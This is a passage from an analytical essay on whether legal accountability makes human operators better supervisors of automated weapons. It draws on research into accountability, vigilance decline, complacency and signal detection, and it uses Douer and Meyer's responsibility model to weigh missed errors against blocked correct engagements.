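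Researchers still dispute whether process or outcome accountability improves judgement more. Sluga's doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Hour of Judgment*, compares the two in experiments on learning from several cues, solving insight problems and choosing decision strategies. Sluga asks whether the differences are robust or depend on conditions that researchers do not yet understand well. An army does not yet have good evidence for choosing one kind of accountability for all its operators.

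### When following the machine is easier to defend

An operator who expects to be questioned may check the machine more carefully, but may also decide that agreeing with it is safest. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found signs of such defensive agreement. They asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a loan application that a lender would review.

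After their first estimate, participants received advice from an algorithm or an estate agent. The advice was always 6% below that estimate, and participants could then revise their figure. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

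Participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy gave its advice a weight of 0.53 when deciding whether to sell and 0.72 when reporting to a lender. Someone who first valued the house at $300,000 would have received advice of $282,000 and revised their estimate to about $290,500 in the first case and $287,000 in the second.

Aghazadeh and colleagues suspected that people who report to others want to look objective and think an algorithm helps them do so. In a follow-up experiment with 101 people, 54% chose the algorithm over the estate agent when the goal was an objective estimate, compared with 37% when the goal was an accurate one, a difference that was only marginally significant.

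The researchers had not predicted the main difference. The house had no true value to judge the answers against, so relying more on the algorithm might have been sensible. The two groups also differed in more than accountability, since selling a house and applying for a loan are different tasks. On a seven-point scale, the reporting group's concern about justifying its use of the advice averaged 3.82, only slightly above the other group's 3.44.

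The difference nearly disappeared when participants learned that 90% of the algorithm's estimates were accurate. The weights were then 0.65 for sellers and 0.70 for people reporting to a lender. The gap narrowed mainly because sellers began to trust the algorithm more, so publishing a weapon's accuracy rate would not necessarily make its operators more sceptical.

The experiment is still relevant to weapons because people who had to justify themselves relied more on the machine. If operators think that investigators will regard the system as objective, they may feel safer approving its recommendation than trusting their own doubts, and accountability would then increase commission errors.

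Professionals also adapt to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) put advertising staff through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. An intelligence officer and an air-defence commander who review the same target may similarly have different superiors in mind.

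### A test in a real workplace

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (Psychological Science, 2026) describes a test inside a company, where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. The researchers tried to make managers more accountable and found no evidence that the gap between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees shrank.

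The researchers think it unlikely that the sample was too small or that the managers were not paying attention. Similar wording did change people's hypothetical decisions in an online experiment. The managers were not supervising machines, and a gap between groups is only an indirect measure of how well the managers judged each employee. Even so, the finding, like the pilots' results, is a reason to expect smaller effects in an air-defence unit than in a laboratory.

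### How a legal inquiry compares

A criminal or disciplinary inquiry into a wrongful engagement meets some of the conditions under which accountability helps, but not others.

Operators can know before a shift that an inquiry may follow an engagement, so the law can in principle encourage them to question their own reasoning before they decide. The inquiry begins after the engagement, when they have a strong reason to defend what they did. If they return to duty while it continues, they may also feel pressure to treat the next similar target the same way, since a change could look like an admission that the first decision was wrong.

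Operators can often guess what a reviewer will ask, even if they don't know which officer or prosecutor will review the case. They will remember their unit's last inquiry, and after a much-publicised killing of civilians they will know which mistake the command most wants to avoid. Their situation is therefore closer to that of people who knew their audience's views, and conformed to them, than to that of people who didn't, and became more self-critical. Operators may also not respect investigators who they think have never worked at a console.

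An inquiry usually holds operators accountable for both the outcome of a decision and the process behind it. Investigators are far more likely to open one after civilians die than after an operator carelessly approves firing at what turns out to be a real missile, so the outcome largely determines which operators have to explain their decisions. Depending on the legal standard of fault, investigators may then examine how the operator made the decision. Operators therefore face some of the uncertainty of outcome accountability without the frequent feedback that helped the forecasters. They also have a reason to keep records that will look good later. Tetlock and Mellers warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that process accountability can lead intelligence analysts to put less effort into understanding the world and more into convincing superiors that they are rigorous.

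Patil and colleagues note that a small change of wording can turn a friendly request for an explanation into a demand that someone defend themselves. They think such changes may affect how people respond, although researchers have not fully tested this. A criminal investigator's questions will almost always sound like a demand for a defence.

A routine review, which requires no criminal penalty, could come closer to the conditions under which accountability improves judgement. A commander might pick engagements at random, including uneventful ones, and have a respected former operator ask how the crew reached each decision. The crew would know in advance that some decisions would be reviewed, but not which ones or what answer the reviewer wanted.

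### "Why did you overrule the system?"

Suppose that two equally skilled operators supervise the same weapon in different units. The first unit's last inquiry was into someone who rejected a correct warning and let a missile through, so the operator there now expects to be questioned for overruling the system. The second unit's last inquiry was into someone who accepted a false warning and shot down a friendly aircraft, so the operator there expects to be questioned for failing to overrule it.

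Suppose two operators each see 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 20 are wrong. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but a correct one sometimes raises more doubt than a wrong one. Doubt follows a bell curve of equal width for both kinds, with the averages 1.5 standard deviations apart. The first operator overrules the system only when doubt is very strong, at least 2 standard deviations above the average for correct recommendations. The second overrules it even when doubt is mild, at least 0.5 standard deviations above that average. The table gives the results for these numbers, which are invented for illustration.

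| Operator | Wrong engagements stopped, out of 20 | Correct engagements blocked, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Expects "Why did you overrule the system?" | 6 | 22 |
| Expects "Why did you not?" | 17 | 302 |
| Expects either question and consults a second source | 17 | 22 |

The second operator stops 11 more wrong engagements than the first but blocks 280 more correct ones. Neither is better at telling a wrong recommendation from a correct one. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about intelligence analysts: unless accountability changes what information people use or how they analyse it, it can only change the mix of errors. The new mix may still be preferable. A unit far from any front line might accept hundreds of blocked shots to save one airliner, while a ship under missile attack could not.

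The third operator cannot prepare for just one question, so they look for evidence that would answer both. In this example, they consult a second source that doubles the average difference in doubt between correct and wrong recommendations. Using the first operator's threshold, they block no more correct engagements than the first operator does, but stop as many wrong ones as the second. Accountability would improve the result only by leading the operator to consult the second source.

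## Can responsibility keep a supervisor alert through a long watch?

Operators will consult a second source only if they notice that something needs checking, and with a reliable weapon they may go weeks before anything does. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War and have found that people detect fewer rare events as a watch goes on. Incentives usually improve overall performance, but they have a smaller and less consistent effect on the decline during a watch.

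### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the British Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report its rare double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. The pattern is a group average, and many individuals don't follow it closely.

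Mackworth also tested remedies, which Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe in *The vigilance decrement*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Urging is much milder than a threat of punishment, but the result is a reason to doubt that people can stay alert for two hours just because they know the task matters.

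Rare signals make the problem worse. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of rows had a larger disc, and people found a smaller share of these rows when they were rarer. People also became more cautious about reporting a signal as the session went on, especially when signals were rare.

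Observers may miss more signals during a long watch because they grow more cautious, become worse at distinguishing signals from everything else, or stop looking. The psychologist John Swets concluded in the 1970s that growing caution often explained the whole decline in detection. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 42 studies and found that observers did become worse at distinguishing signals in many kinds of task. McCarley and colleagues (2026), cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, attribute the decline to caution, lapses of attention and guessing, rather than any loss of ability to distinguish signals.

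Accountability might help when an operator sees something odd but hesitates to report it. They might speak up if they expected punishment for staying silent, though they would probably also raise more false alarms. Accountability might help less when an operator's mind has wandered, because they won't notice anything odd to report.

### Worn out or bored

Psychologists have two main explanations for the decline. On the depletion account, watching for signals is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, and people need rest to restore it. A reward might make them try harder from the start, but their attention would still decline, perhaps even faster. On the underload account, the watch is too dull to hold people's attention, so they start thinking about other things (*mind wandering*). Motivation should then reduce the decline, because people with a good reason to keep watching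 are less likely to let their minds wander.

A newer version of the second idea treats attention as a continuing choice. On this view, people weigh the value of the task against whatever else they could be thinking about, usually without noticing. An incentive should then prevent the decline only if as much is at stake at the end of the watch as at the beginning. Paying someone a few cents for each signal doesn't meet this condition, because the amount left to earn shrinks as the watch goes on.

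There is evidence for both accounts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which performance declined more steeply on harder tasks, and others in which people did worse when they had too little to do. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory fully explains the decline. In an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, participants got worse over two hours, then recovered when the researchers offered them an incentive. They evidently had some attention left, which is hard to explain by depletion alone.

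### What incentives change

The most relevant experiments put money at risk. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) showed young adults a stream of photographs that changed about every 0.8 seconds. Participants had to press a button for each city scene but not for the one picture in ten that showed mountains. The typical error was to press out of habit, a little like approving a wrong recommendation after many correct ones.

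Each participant started with $18. In one version of the task, every mistaken press cost 25 cents. In the other, participants would lose all $18 if they pressed for one mountain picture, marked by a green outline. They believed it could appear at any time, but it always came after the ten minutes the researchers analysed. Participants couldn't protect their money by pressing less, because they also had to press correctly for the city scene just before that picture.

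The researchers measured accuracy with a score called d′, which rises as people get better at telling the two kinds of picture apart. One group with no money at stake averaged 2.87 and lost about one point over ten minutes. The table shows the average fall in d′ per minute in groups of about 18 people.

| Money at stake | Task done first | Task done second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | Not tested |
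| 25 cents for each mistaken press | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| $18 on one picture | 0.105 in one group, 0.033 in another | 0.01 and 0.003 in two groups, a rise of 0.017 in a third |

People performed better overall in both paid versions than an unpaid group had in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory. But performance still declined over time when people lost small amounts as they went, as it had with small rewards in the earlier experiment. When people risked losing $18 at once, none of the three groups that had already spent ten minutes on the task declined significantly. Of the two groups new to the task, one declined as usual and the other did not decline significantly.

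This is encouraging for the idea that legal responsibility keeps operators alert. A criminal penalty is more like the $18 picture than the running losses, since a single mistake at an unknown moment could bring the whole penalty. Trained operators also resemble the practised groups. But participants knew that the decisive picture would appear during a short session, and until then they had to decide whether to press each time a new picture appeared, which was more than once a second. Esterman and colleagues acknowledge that a decline might have appeared in a longer task.

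The threat of loss may also motivate people more than the prospect of gain, which is the main finding of *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making*. In that study, 30 students reacted as fast as they could to a running counter, with money to gain, money to lose or neither. They too waited only briefly between targets, as each ten-minute run contained about 80.

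Other incentives have slowed the decline without stopping it. In *Inattention over time-on-task*, Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025) analysed two studies in which students watched a stream of letters for about 20 minutes and pressed a key whenever a letter repeated. They could also play a video on the same screen. The researchers told half of them that they could leave early if they did well. These students detected more repeats, and their detection rate still fell, but more slowly than the other group's. The difference in decline was small in both studies, accounting for about 2% of the variation that other effects left unexplained.

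The promise of leaving early also seems to have worked partly because it led students to leave the video off. In the first study, the typical student without the promise played it for about 212 of the 468 letters, compared with 15 for the typical student with the promise. An operator whose console has no video doesn't have that easy distraction to give up, though many operators will have a phone or a colleague to talk to.

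In the second study, Drody and colleagues asked 284 students during the task how motivated they were. Motivation kept falling in both groups, though more slowly among those who hoped to leave early. An incentive that fades noticeably within 20 minutes is a poor model for a statute meant to work for years, unless something keeps reminding operators of the statute.

Motivation also does not guarantee that people stay accurate. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students did a ten-minute task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. Accuracy fell by about 7% from the first third of the task to the last, and mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy. Those who said afterwards that they had been motivated showed a smaller increase in mind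 wandering and steadier response times, but their accuracy did not decline significantly more slowly. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that motivation reduces the decline in performance, but the results support that only for response times.

High stakes may keep people alert when small payments can't, but no laboratory can match the stakes of a real watch. Missing a cancer on a mammogram has serious consequences, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which mammogram readers' ability to detect the signs did not decline over time. This may not be because of the stakes, since each mammogram requires a decision and the reader is never just waiting for something to happen. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline in vigilance is largely a product of making people keep watch in artificial conditions. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that it also appears in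 realistic studies of automated driving and in military monitoring. If Hancock is right that the problem comes from imposing the watch on people, adding a legal duty would not remove that cause.

### Complacency grows with success

The vigilance decrement develops within a single watch, and a break can reverse it. Complacency can build up over many watches as operators learn that the machine rarely fails.

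Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which Coco cites in support of his proposal, treats complacency as a problem of how people divide their attention. Operators with other work to do give the automation less attention, especially if it has been consistently reliable. This happens to experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions alone remove it. That fits the flight-simulator experiment in which students still followed some of the aid's wrong instructions after learning how it could mislead them.

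An earlier experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues shows that other work can make people worse at supervising automation. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) describe it in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. People without pilot training did a simulated flight task that involved steering, managing fuel and watching for engine faults. They detected more than 70% of the faults when they watched the engines themselves. When automation took over watching the engines and they kept the other two jobs, they caught far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job.

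The participants in that experiment were evidently able to catch the failures but missed them because they had other tasks. Accountability might lead an operator to check the automation more often, but that would leave less time for other work, such as monitoring the radio or a second screen. Removing the competing work would help more directly, and only a commander can do that.

Professionals who are responsible for safety can still fail to stay alert. Pilots answer for the safety of their aircraft, yet a review of reports to NASA's aviation safety database found a probable vigilance failure in 77% of the incidents that seemed to involve over-reliance on automation. The reports can't show how many failures responsibility prevented, because pilots had little reason to report flights on which they stayed alert and nothing went wrong.

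### Mind wandering under automation

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), the same three researchers, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise a more reliable machine. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised the autopilot of a simulated drone as it steered around obstacles. Each volunteer did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side of an obstacle 27 times out of 67 in one session and five times out of 67 in the other. About every two minutes, the researchers used a second screen to ask the volunteers what they had been thinking about.

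The share of answers describing thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Another third of the late answers described thoughts related to the task but not focused on it, such as volunteers' thoughts about their own performance. That left at most a fifth in which the volunteer was concentrating on what the drone was doing.

Volunteers trusted the less reliable autopilot less, rating it 2.93 out of 5 compared with 3.82 for the better one, but reliability made no significant difference to how much their minds wandered. This casts doubt on the idea that accountability will keep operators alert by making them more suspicious of the machine. However, the volunteers were new to the job, and even the better autopilot failed about once every ten minutes, so they had little chance to develop the complacency of an experienced operator.

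When volunteers' thoughts were unrelated to the task, they found the task less demanding, their pupils were smaller and they blinked more often. Gouraud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the volunteers had partly disengaged from the screen. Pupils were also slightly smaller when volunteers were thinking about the task without focusing on it, for example about how well they were performing. Responsibility might therefore distract operators rather than keep them alert if it makes them worry about a future inquiry, though nobody has tested this.

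The volunteers still caught most of the autopilot's mistakes, about 87% in the less reliable session and 92% in the more reliable one. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, so even someone whose mind had wandered had a cue. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervisors' minds wander than that mind-wandering makes them miss errors. A weapon that has wrongly classified an airliner as a missile may not give its supervisor a similar cue.

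Experienced operators show the effect too. In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, described in a review by Gouraud and colleagues, airline pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no need to interact with the system. The pilots could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters.

### Months of waiting for one error

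Suppose a crew stands one four-hour watch a day and its weapon makes one dangerous error in three months. By the time the error comes, the crew will have watched for about 360 hours, more than 2,000 times the length of Esterman's ten-minute task. The crew won't have been losing alertness that whole time, because each watch begins after a rest. But every quiet watch gives the crew more evidence that checking isn't worth the effort.

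The long wait between errors also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose an operator would pay $100,000 to avoid prosecution, and missing an error would certainly lead to it. If the machine makes one error in every 1,000 hours, the threat is worth $100 for each hour of watching. That is close to the rate in Esterman's experiment, where $18 was at stake in a 12-minute session. If the machine makes one error in every 10 million hours, the threat is worth one cent an hour. These figures are invented and real people don't calculate this way, but a penalty of fixed size gives operators less reason to watch as the machine improves.

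People may respond even less than the calculation implies. Gouraud and colleagues note in their review that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. An operator who thinks the machine won't fail at all won't fear even a severe penalty for missing a failure.

Seeing an error can make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained faults that were not flagged on screen. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are very small, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive. Participants who missed a fault were also often highly confident in their work, so an operator can feel fully responsible for a check and still not realise how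 poor it was.

The operator's role affects which of these problems matters most. A person in the loop gets a request for each engagement, which breaks up the watch much as Mackworth's telephone call did. Their main risk is complacency, since after many requests they may approve one without checking it. A person on the loop, or one watching for threats that the machine has failed to report, may get no prompt and so depends much more on sustained attention.

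### Checks that don't depend on staying alert

Supporters of legal responsibility can reply that it might improve supervision by changing operators' habits, even if it doesn't sustain their attention. An operator who expects to be held responsible for an engagement could compare the display with a second source every 15 minutes and log the result, even on a dull night. Remembering this routine is much easier than staying alert for four hours.

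Early research offers some support for this. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched a clock-like device while also responding to occasional flashes of light. When they were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes, their detection declined much less and their responses slowed much less. A scheduled check might help in a similar way by breaking up the watch, as well as revealing any problems present at the time.

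Such a check is more likely to catch an error that lasts longer. If a sensor is badly calibrated or a map is out of date, a check every 15 minutes could catch the problem within a quarter of an hour. If a false classification appears at a random moment and leaves ten seconds to act, a one-minute check every 15 minutes would overlap with it only about 8% of the time. Scheduled checks are much better suited to lasting faults than to the sudden false alarms that an air-defence crew fears most.

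It is also unclear how much of the benefit would come from legal responsibility. A commander can order a check every 15 minutes without any new law. The law would add something only if it made operators more likely to do the check properly after 200 nights of finding nothing. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. Operators who mainly fear an inquiry may also fill in the log without checking properly.

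To catch sudden errors, an operator could check a second source before approving each engagement request, instead of checking at set times. The request gets their attention, so they don't have to stay alert while they wait. This requires a second source and enough time to read it.

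## How much can a more careful supervisor improve the result?

An operator who stays alert and checks every engagement request will still miss some errors, because the evidence is often ambiguous. The operator can catch more of them by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or by overruling the machine on weaker evidence, which also blocks more correct engagements. Researchers can estimate the value of each separately with signal detection theory, a mathematical method used in psychology, medicine and radar work.

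### Sensitivity and the criterion

The theory describes an observer who looks for a signal among things that resemble it. For a supervisor, the signal is a machine error. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average than correct ones, but some correct outputs raise as much doubt as some wrong ones.

*Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the supervisor tells wrong outputs from right ones. It measures how much more doubt wrong outputs raise than right ones on average, in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the supervisor can't tell them apart. A randomly chosen wrong output raises more doubt than a randomly chosen right one 86% of the time at a d′ of 1.5, and 96% of the time at 2.5.

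The *criterion* is how much doubt it takes for the supervisor to overrule the machine. The best criterion depends on how often the machine is wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs. Overruling makes sense when the expected cost of accepting the output is higher than the expected cost of rejecting it:

P(wrong, given the evidence) × cost of a missed error > P(right, given the evidence) × cost of over-rejection

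Rearranging this with Bayes' rule gives a threshold, β*. The supervisor should overrule only if the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

β* = [P(machine right) ÷ P(machine wrong)] × [cost of over-rejection ÷ cost of a missed error]

This version assigns no penalty to correct decisions. If the machine is right 98% of the time and both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, β* is 49, so the supervisor needs strong evidence before stepping in. If the machine is right 99.9% of the time, β* rises to 999.

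A legal penalty for missed errors makes missing one worse for the operator. This lowers β*, the optimal threshold for overruling the machine, so the operator overrules it on weaker evidence. The penalty improves d′, the operator's ability to tell the machine's errors from its correct decisions, only if it leads the operator to get better information, such as by looking at a second camera feed or learning how the machine tends to fail.

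### A thousand recommendations to fire

Suppose a weapon recommends 1,000 engagements and 20 of them are wrong. The table shows results for supervisors who use the best criterion for the consequences they face. The figures are invented and based on the assumptions that doubt follows bell curves of equal width and that attention never fades during a watch.

| Sensitivity | Cost of a missed error, compared with an over-rejection | Wrong engagements stopped, out of 20 | Correct engagements blocked, out of 980 | Correct decisions overall |
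|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Equal | 0.7 | 0.4 | 98.0% |
| 1.5 | 20 times as high | 11 | 87 | 90.4% |
| 2.5 | 20 times as high | 16 | 53 | 94.3% |
| 2.5 | Equal | 8 | 2 | 98.5% |

The first supervisor rarely intervenes and adds almost nothing to the machine's performance. This is the best policy for someone with that sensitivity and those costs, even though it looks like complacency, because nearly every doubt is a false alarm.

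When a missed error counts 20 times as much, the same supervisor stops about 11 wrong engagements, and missed errors fall from about 19 to 9. But overall accuracy falls from 98% to about 90%, because the supervisor now blocks 87 correct engagements. The supervisor blocks about eight more correct engagements for each additional error caught.

If the higher stakes also lead the supervisor to find better information, raising d′ to 2.5, the supervisor stops more wrong engagements (about 16) and blocks fewer correct ones (about 53).

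The last row shows a supervisor who gets the better information but no new penalty. This can be compared with the second row by counting each over-rejection as one unit of harm and each missed error as 20. With no supervisor, the 20 wrong engagements would do 400 units of harm. The penalty alone reduces this to about 263, the better information alone to about 251, and the two together to about 127. So in this example, a second camera feed reduces harm slightly more than a penalty does, even when missed errors really are 20 times as bad as over-rejections.

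The two operators in the earlier example, who expected opposite questions from an inquiry, also had a d′ of 1.5. The one who expected to be asked "Why did you overrule the system?" behaved as if a missed error were about 7.5 times as bad as an over-rejection. The other behaved as if it were about 71 times as bad. Their last inquiry could have had this effect even if neither of them had thought about how bad each error was.

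### When a penalty is too heavy

A penalty improves the criterion only if operators previously cared too little about missed errors. An operator who already dreads killing a friendly crew may be using a sensible criterion, and a further threat could shift it too far.

Suppose a missed error is 20 times as bad as an over-rejection, but the threat of prison makes it feel 200 times as bad to the supervisor. A supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 would then stop 19 of the 20 wrong engagements, an excellent result in a report that covered only wrongful attacks. But they would also block about 563 of the 980 correct engagements. The total harm would be about 581 units, compared with 400 if the weapon had no supervisor.

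If the penalties for a missed error and an over-rejection both double, β* stays the same, so the operator has no reason to become more suspicious or more trusting. But they have more reason to look for better information, because avoiding each mistake now matters twice as much to them. In practice, inquiries mostly follow wrongful killings, so operators rarely face balanced penalties.

### Whose costs count

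A military unit and a civilian can reasonably prefer different rows of the table. A family living near suspected targets gains a lot from a supervisor who stops 11 wrong strikes rather than one, and may lose nothing when that supervisor also blocks 87 correct ones. But the soldiers whom those 87 strikes would have protected could die.

The interests don't always divide this way. If the weapon defends a city against missiles, the civilians below are also at risk when the supervisor rejects too many real targets. Passengers in a nearby airliner are at risk mainly from the supervisor approving a false target.

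The harm from over-rejection also depends on whether the decision can wait. If a Maven reviewer wrongly rejects a target, somebody can often recheck it and approve the strike the next day, but if a Patriot operator wrongly rejects a warning, the missile lands. A rule that makes operators more suspicious would therefore do much less damage in a targeting office than at an air-defence console. Overruling the machine can also kill civilians, as it did when the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected correct data.

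The benefit of more careful supervision also depends on how rare the machine's errors are. If one output in 10,000 is wrong and missing an error is 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the best criterion for rejecting outputs is very strict. A supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 who used it would catch fewer than one error in 2,000, and one with a d′ of 2.5 would catch about 11%. A more careful supervisor can therefore considerably improve the results of a mediocre weapon, but needs exceptionally good information to improve those of a very reliable one.

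### How much of the outcome the operator decides

Douer and Meyer turned this idea into a measure of causal responsibility. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an event has several possible results with probabilities p, its entropy is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event whose result is certain has an entropy of zero. For a weapon that classifies objects and a person who decides whether to engage them, the operator's causal responsibility is:

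responsibility = H(engagement, given the machine's classification) ÷ H(engagement)

The numerator is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire that remains once the machine's classification is known. This uncertainty comes from the operator. Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets. If the operator always follows the label, the label determines whether the weapon fires, so the operator's responsibility is 0%. If the operator ignores the label completely, responsibility is 100%. If the operator departs from the label one time in ten, whichever label the machine gives, responsibility is about 47%.

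The last figure shows that the measure isn't simply the share of decisions that the operator changed. It also doesn't measure how good the changes were, so an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their theoretical calculations by assuming a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and makes the best use of all the information. The result is how much responsibility the operator *should* take, given what the operator and the machine can each see.

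Douer and Meyer calculated this for a simplified automated weapon. One object in five was a real target, the operator and the machine looked at different evidence, and both gave the same weight to each kind of mistake. The operator's responsibility fell as the machine's sensitivity rose, and rose with the operator's own sensitivity:

| Machine's d′ compared with the operator's | Operator's causal responsibility |
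|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| More than three times as high | Close to 0% |

These results were the same for an operator in the loop and an operator on the loop, because both have the same information and the final say. This is true only if time is ignored. An operator on the loop who needs 15 seconds to decide but gets 10 cannot intervene in time, while an operator in the loop can at least withhold approval.

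The assumption that the operator has separate evidence, such as a camera feed when the machine uses radar, is also generous. Many operators see only a display generated by the machine, so their real share could be lower than the figure in the table.

For an operator to do more to improve the result, someone has to let the operator see or know more, which a law can't do by itself.

An operator's causal responsibility can also rise without the operator becoming any better at recognising targets. Douer and Meyer found that when the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, a rational operator's share of causal responsibility is below 10% if both use similar criteria. It rises to between 40% and 50% if their criteria differ by a factor of more than ten, because the operator has to override a machine whose designers weighed mistakes differently. A heavy penalty on operators could create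 such a difference if nobody adjusts the weapon to match.

The model describes averages over many decisions, so it can't establish how much one operator contributed to one wrongful engagement. A later extension, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), adds two measures for a single past event, which are closer to what an investigator needs.

### A false alarm in a dairy

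*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty. Pressing the button then ruins the milk. An operator who suspects a false alert can leave the room for about 15 minutes, climb the tank and look inside.

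Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was full about 90% of the time. That would be a useful check on a poor sensor, but an alert from these sensors is correct 99.975% of the time. Even if the operator believes that the tank still contains milk after an alert, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty.

A ruined tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless check costs 750 in lost production. An operator who suspects a false alert therefore faces an expected cost of about 748 shekels for climbing the tank and about 11 for pressing the button. The best policy is to obey every alert, which makes the operator's causal responsibility zero.

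A threat of punishment could change the operator's behaviour, but it would make the factory worse off. An operator who climbed the tank at every suspicion would make about 440 wasted trips for each tank of milk saved, which would cost the factory about 330,000 shekels to save about 5,000.

The researchers then told five employees a story about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the person had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. The researchers asked only one employee from each job, so these answers are only an illustration.

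The supervisor in the story may also have had a point when he said that the operator could have called him, since he had filled that tank half an hour earlier. The calculation left out this option. By the same figures, calling on suspicion would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 11 shekels, which a short call might. The operator could then improve the result, so the answer of zero depends on which checks are available. Similarly, a weapon operator could contribute more if querying another unit took five seconds instead of five minutes.

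### Users who made a good system worse

People don't always take the share of responsibility that is best according to the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw rectangles of different heights, which represented items, and had to reject the defective ones, which were taller on average. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified each item. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

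The researchers controlled how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. This set how well students could tell them apart without help (d′), which was 1 for half of the students and 2.3 for the other half. Each student judged 100 items with a poor system (d′ of 1) and 100 with a good one (d′ of 2.3). The researchers used the second 50 items of each 100 to compare the students' actual share of responsibility with the best possible share.

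| Student's d′ | System's d′ | d′ of the two together | Best share of responsibility | Share students took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 47% | 60% |

The second row is the most important for automated weapons. When working with the good system, students with poor information took almost four times as much responsibility as they should have. Their combined d′ was 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the light every time. With a neutral criterion, that is the difference between about 84% and 87% correct.

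Students in both groups recognized that the system was good, rating it well above the poor one. Douer and Meyer conclude that the less accurate students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's, and so gave its advice too little weight.

This happened without any threat of punishment, and nobody has tested whether a threat would make it worse, though it easily could. Someone who expects to answer personally for a mistake may find it hard to let a machine decide, even when that is best. Douer and Meyer mention the opposite danger, that a supervisor who contributes little may lose interest and stop checking.

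In the last row, where the student and the system were both good and had separate information, they did better together than either could alone. A more careful supervisor can therefore improve even a good system, provided the supervisor has good information of their own. These students still fell short of the best possible combined d′ of 3.0, so better training in how to combine the two sources could have helped.

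In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave 30 students with a d′ of 1 two versions of the good system. One used the criterion that would earn the students the most points. The other flagged almost anything suspicious, so it caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones. With the first version, the students' best share of responsibility was 12%, and they took 43%. With the second, it was 73%, and they took 85%.

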